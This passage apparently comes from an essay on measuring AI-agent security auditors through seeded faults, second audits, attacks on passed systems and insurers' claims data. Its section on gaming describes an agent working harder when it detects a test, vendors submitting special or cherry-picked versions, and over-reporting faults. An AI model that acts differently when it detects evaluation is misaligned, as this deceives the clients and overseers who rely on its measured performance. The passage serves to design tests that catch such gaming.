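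| Yearly breach rate, auditor A's clients | Yearly breach rate, auditor B's clients | Organisations needed per auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 |
| 5% | 3% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 1.21% | 0.97% | 29,000 |

The last row starts from the claim rate of Coalition's smallest clients and reduces it by a fifth, the same proportion as in the first row. Few auditors have close to 6,700 clients, let alone 29,000. Delve claimed about 1,700 customers, so even four years of complete records on all of them would only just reach the number in the first row.

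Four years is also far too long to wait. A SOC 2 report may cover a year and come out a month or more later, and it then takes another year to see whether the organisation has a breach. Some breaches also take a long time to come to light. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that attacks using unknown flaws last 312 days on average before anyone discloses the flaw. By the time the results are in, the vendor will have replaced the model several times, and the score will apply to a version that is no longer sold.

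Insurers are the natural source of this data, because they know which companies made claims and could ask who audited them. No insurer seems to have published claims by auditor. Such figures would have the same selection bias as the studies of certified organisations, even after adjusting for size and industry, because a strict auditor may attract careful companies and then get credit for their habits. Randomly assigning auditors to companies would solve this, as it did in Gujarat. Claims also undercount breaches, since some companies have no policy and others don't report small losses.

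Outcome data is more useful for checking the other methods than for ranking auditors. Suppose insurers pool data on 20,000 clients of many different auditors and split the clients into two equal groups by how well their auditor did on seeded faults. They could then detect a difference between breach rates of 5% and 4%. If clients of the high-scoring auditors had no fewer breaches, the seeded-fault test would probably be measuring the wrong faults.

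Insurers could also count something more common than a breach, such as a remote desktop exposed to the internet six months after a clean audit. If this happened to 20% of one auditor's clients and 15% of another's, about 900 clients of each would be enough to detect the difference. Exposed remote desktops are known to be linked to claims, so counting them is a reasonable substitute for counting breaches, although an auditor could learn to look for exposed desktops and little else.

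### A combined scheme

The methods fail in different ways, so a good scheme would use several and look for disagreement between their results. If an agent finds 90% of planted faults, but second audits suggest it finds only half of the real ones, either it recognises when it is being tested or the planted faults are too easy. If it does well on both measures and attackers still breach the systems it passed, the standard probably leaves out something important.

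| Part of the scheme | Who does it | What they publish |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults and paired changes, for each new version of an agent | An independent test body | Sensitivity for each type of fault, false alarms, and the number of attempts |
| Second audits of a random sample of clients | People and agents using other methods | Estimated share of real faults missed |
| Direct tests and attacks on a random sample of passed systems | Security testers whom the test body chooses | Share of passes that were wrong, and the effort each break-in took |
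| Claims and later exposures | Insurers | Results by auditor, adjusted for clients' size and industry |

The test body should hold the test faults and sell nothing, including training and advice, to auditors or the organizations they audit. It could be a university institute, a non-profit, or a laboratory that several insurers own together. Insurers have the most to gain from accurate audits, but they would need to share the results with hospitals and others that rely on the audits and are not their customers.

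Neither the auditor nor the auditee should choose the testers or pay them directly. A flat fee on every audit report could go into a central fund, as in Gujarat. A $100 fee on 10,000 reports a year would raise $1 million. At the Defense Department's prices, that would pay for only one or two human-led assessments, so agents would have to do most of the testing, with people checking their findings. If money is short, the seeded tests should come first, because they can produce results within days of a new model's release. Direct tests of a few passed controls, such as trying to log in as root, are the next cheapest and the hardest to dispute.

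The published results should name the accounting firm, the agent and its version, and include confidence intervals so that readers don't treat 62% as better than 60% when the difference could be chance. They should give separate scores for the agent alone and for the agent with its human reviewers. If the reviewers raise sensitivity from 60% to 85%, a relying party should know that the firm can't halve its reviewing staff and keep the score. Live faults and clients' names should stay secret, and owners should get time to fix any weakness before its details are published. The test body should also publish its own mistakes, since a wrong answer key could ruin a good product.

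No US body can currently force SOC 2 auditors to take part. An insurer could start on its own by accepting reports only from firms that have taken the test, or by charging those firms' clients less. The first firms to volunteer would probably be those that expect to do well, so early average scores would overstate the industry's quality.

### How the score would be gamed

Once the score affects sales, vendors will try to raise it without auditing any better. The crudest ways are to submit a special version of the agent or to have the ordinary one work harder when it detects a test, much as the software in Volkswagen's cars did. The test body should therefore also buy audits anonymously through ordinary client accounts and compare the agent's logs with those from known tests. If the agent opens 4,000 records during a known test but only 200 for a paying client of the same size, the client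 isn't getting the product that was tested, even if the model is identical.

Repeated attempts can also inflate a score, though less obviously. Suppose a vendor submits 20 slightly different versions, each with a true sensitivity of 60%, to a test with 50 fresh faults each time. By luck alone, the best of them will score about 73% on average. The vendor can then advertise that version without mentioning the others. Publishing every attempt would prevent this, as would requiring the winning version to be retested before anyone quotes its score.

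A vendor could also make its agent report every possible fault, which would raise its sensitivity on planted faults. DeepSeek's results in Xue's experiment show how good over-reporting can look if nobody counts false alarms. The test should penalise false alarms, but not so heavily that agents stop reporting serious doubts. In the 1,000-control example, an auditor with 57 false alarms was still the better choice because it missed only five faults.

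It is harder to stop developers from training agents on the types of fault that the test body often plants, and such training isn't always bad. If the test often includes faults involving contractors' accounts and agents get better at finding them, clients benefit. But the training does harm when developers neglect other types of fault. The test body should take new faults from recent breaches and insurance claims, and never publish examples of some types. It should also pay outside attackers to suggest faults, because its own staff will run out of ideas.

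Auditors can game outcome scores in a different way, by dropping risky clients. An auditor that turns away hospitals and large banks will soon have an excellent claims record. Its figures should therefore include clients it dropped in the past year, and the test body should report how many there were. Auditors may also argue that every break-in came through a system outside the audit's scope. Testers should fix the scope before the attack and publish how often attackers got in through systems outside it, because an auditor gives relying parties little protection if its clients' weak servers are always just out of scope.

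The test body can itself become lenient. If three large vendors provide most of the audits, their fees provide most of its income, and its staff may hope to work for them. A second body could repeat a small random sample of its tests, at a cost of perhaps a few per cent of the budget. Somebody would have to pay that body too, but it would only need to repeat measurements, and a planted fault that an agent missed should still be there when the second body repeats the test.
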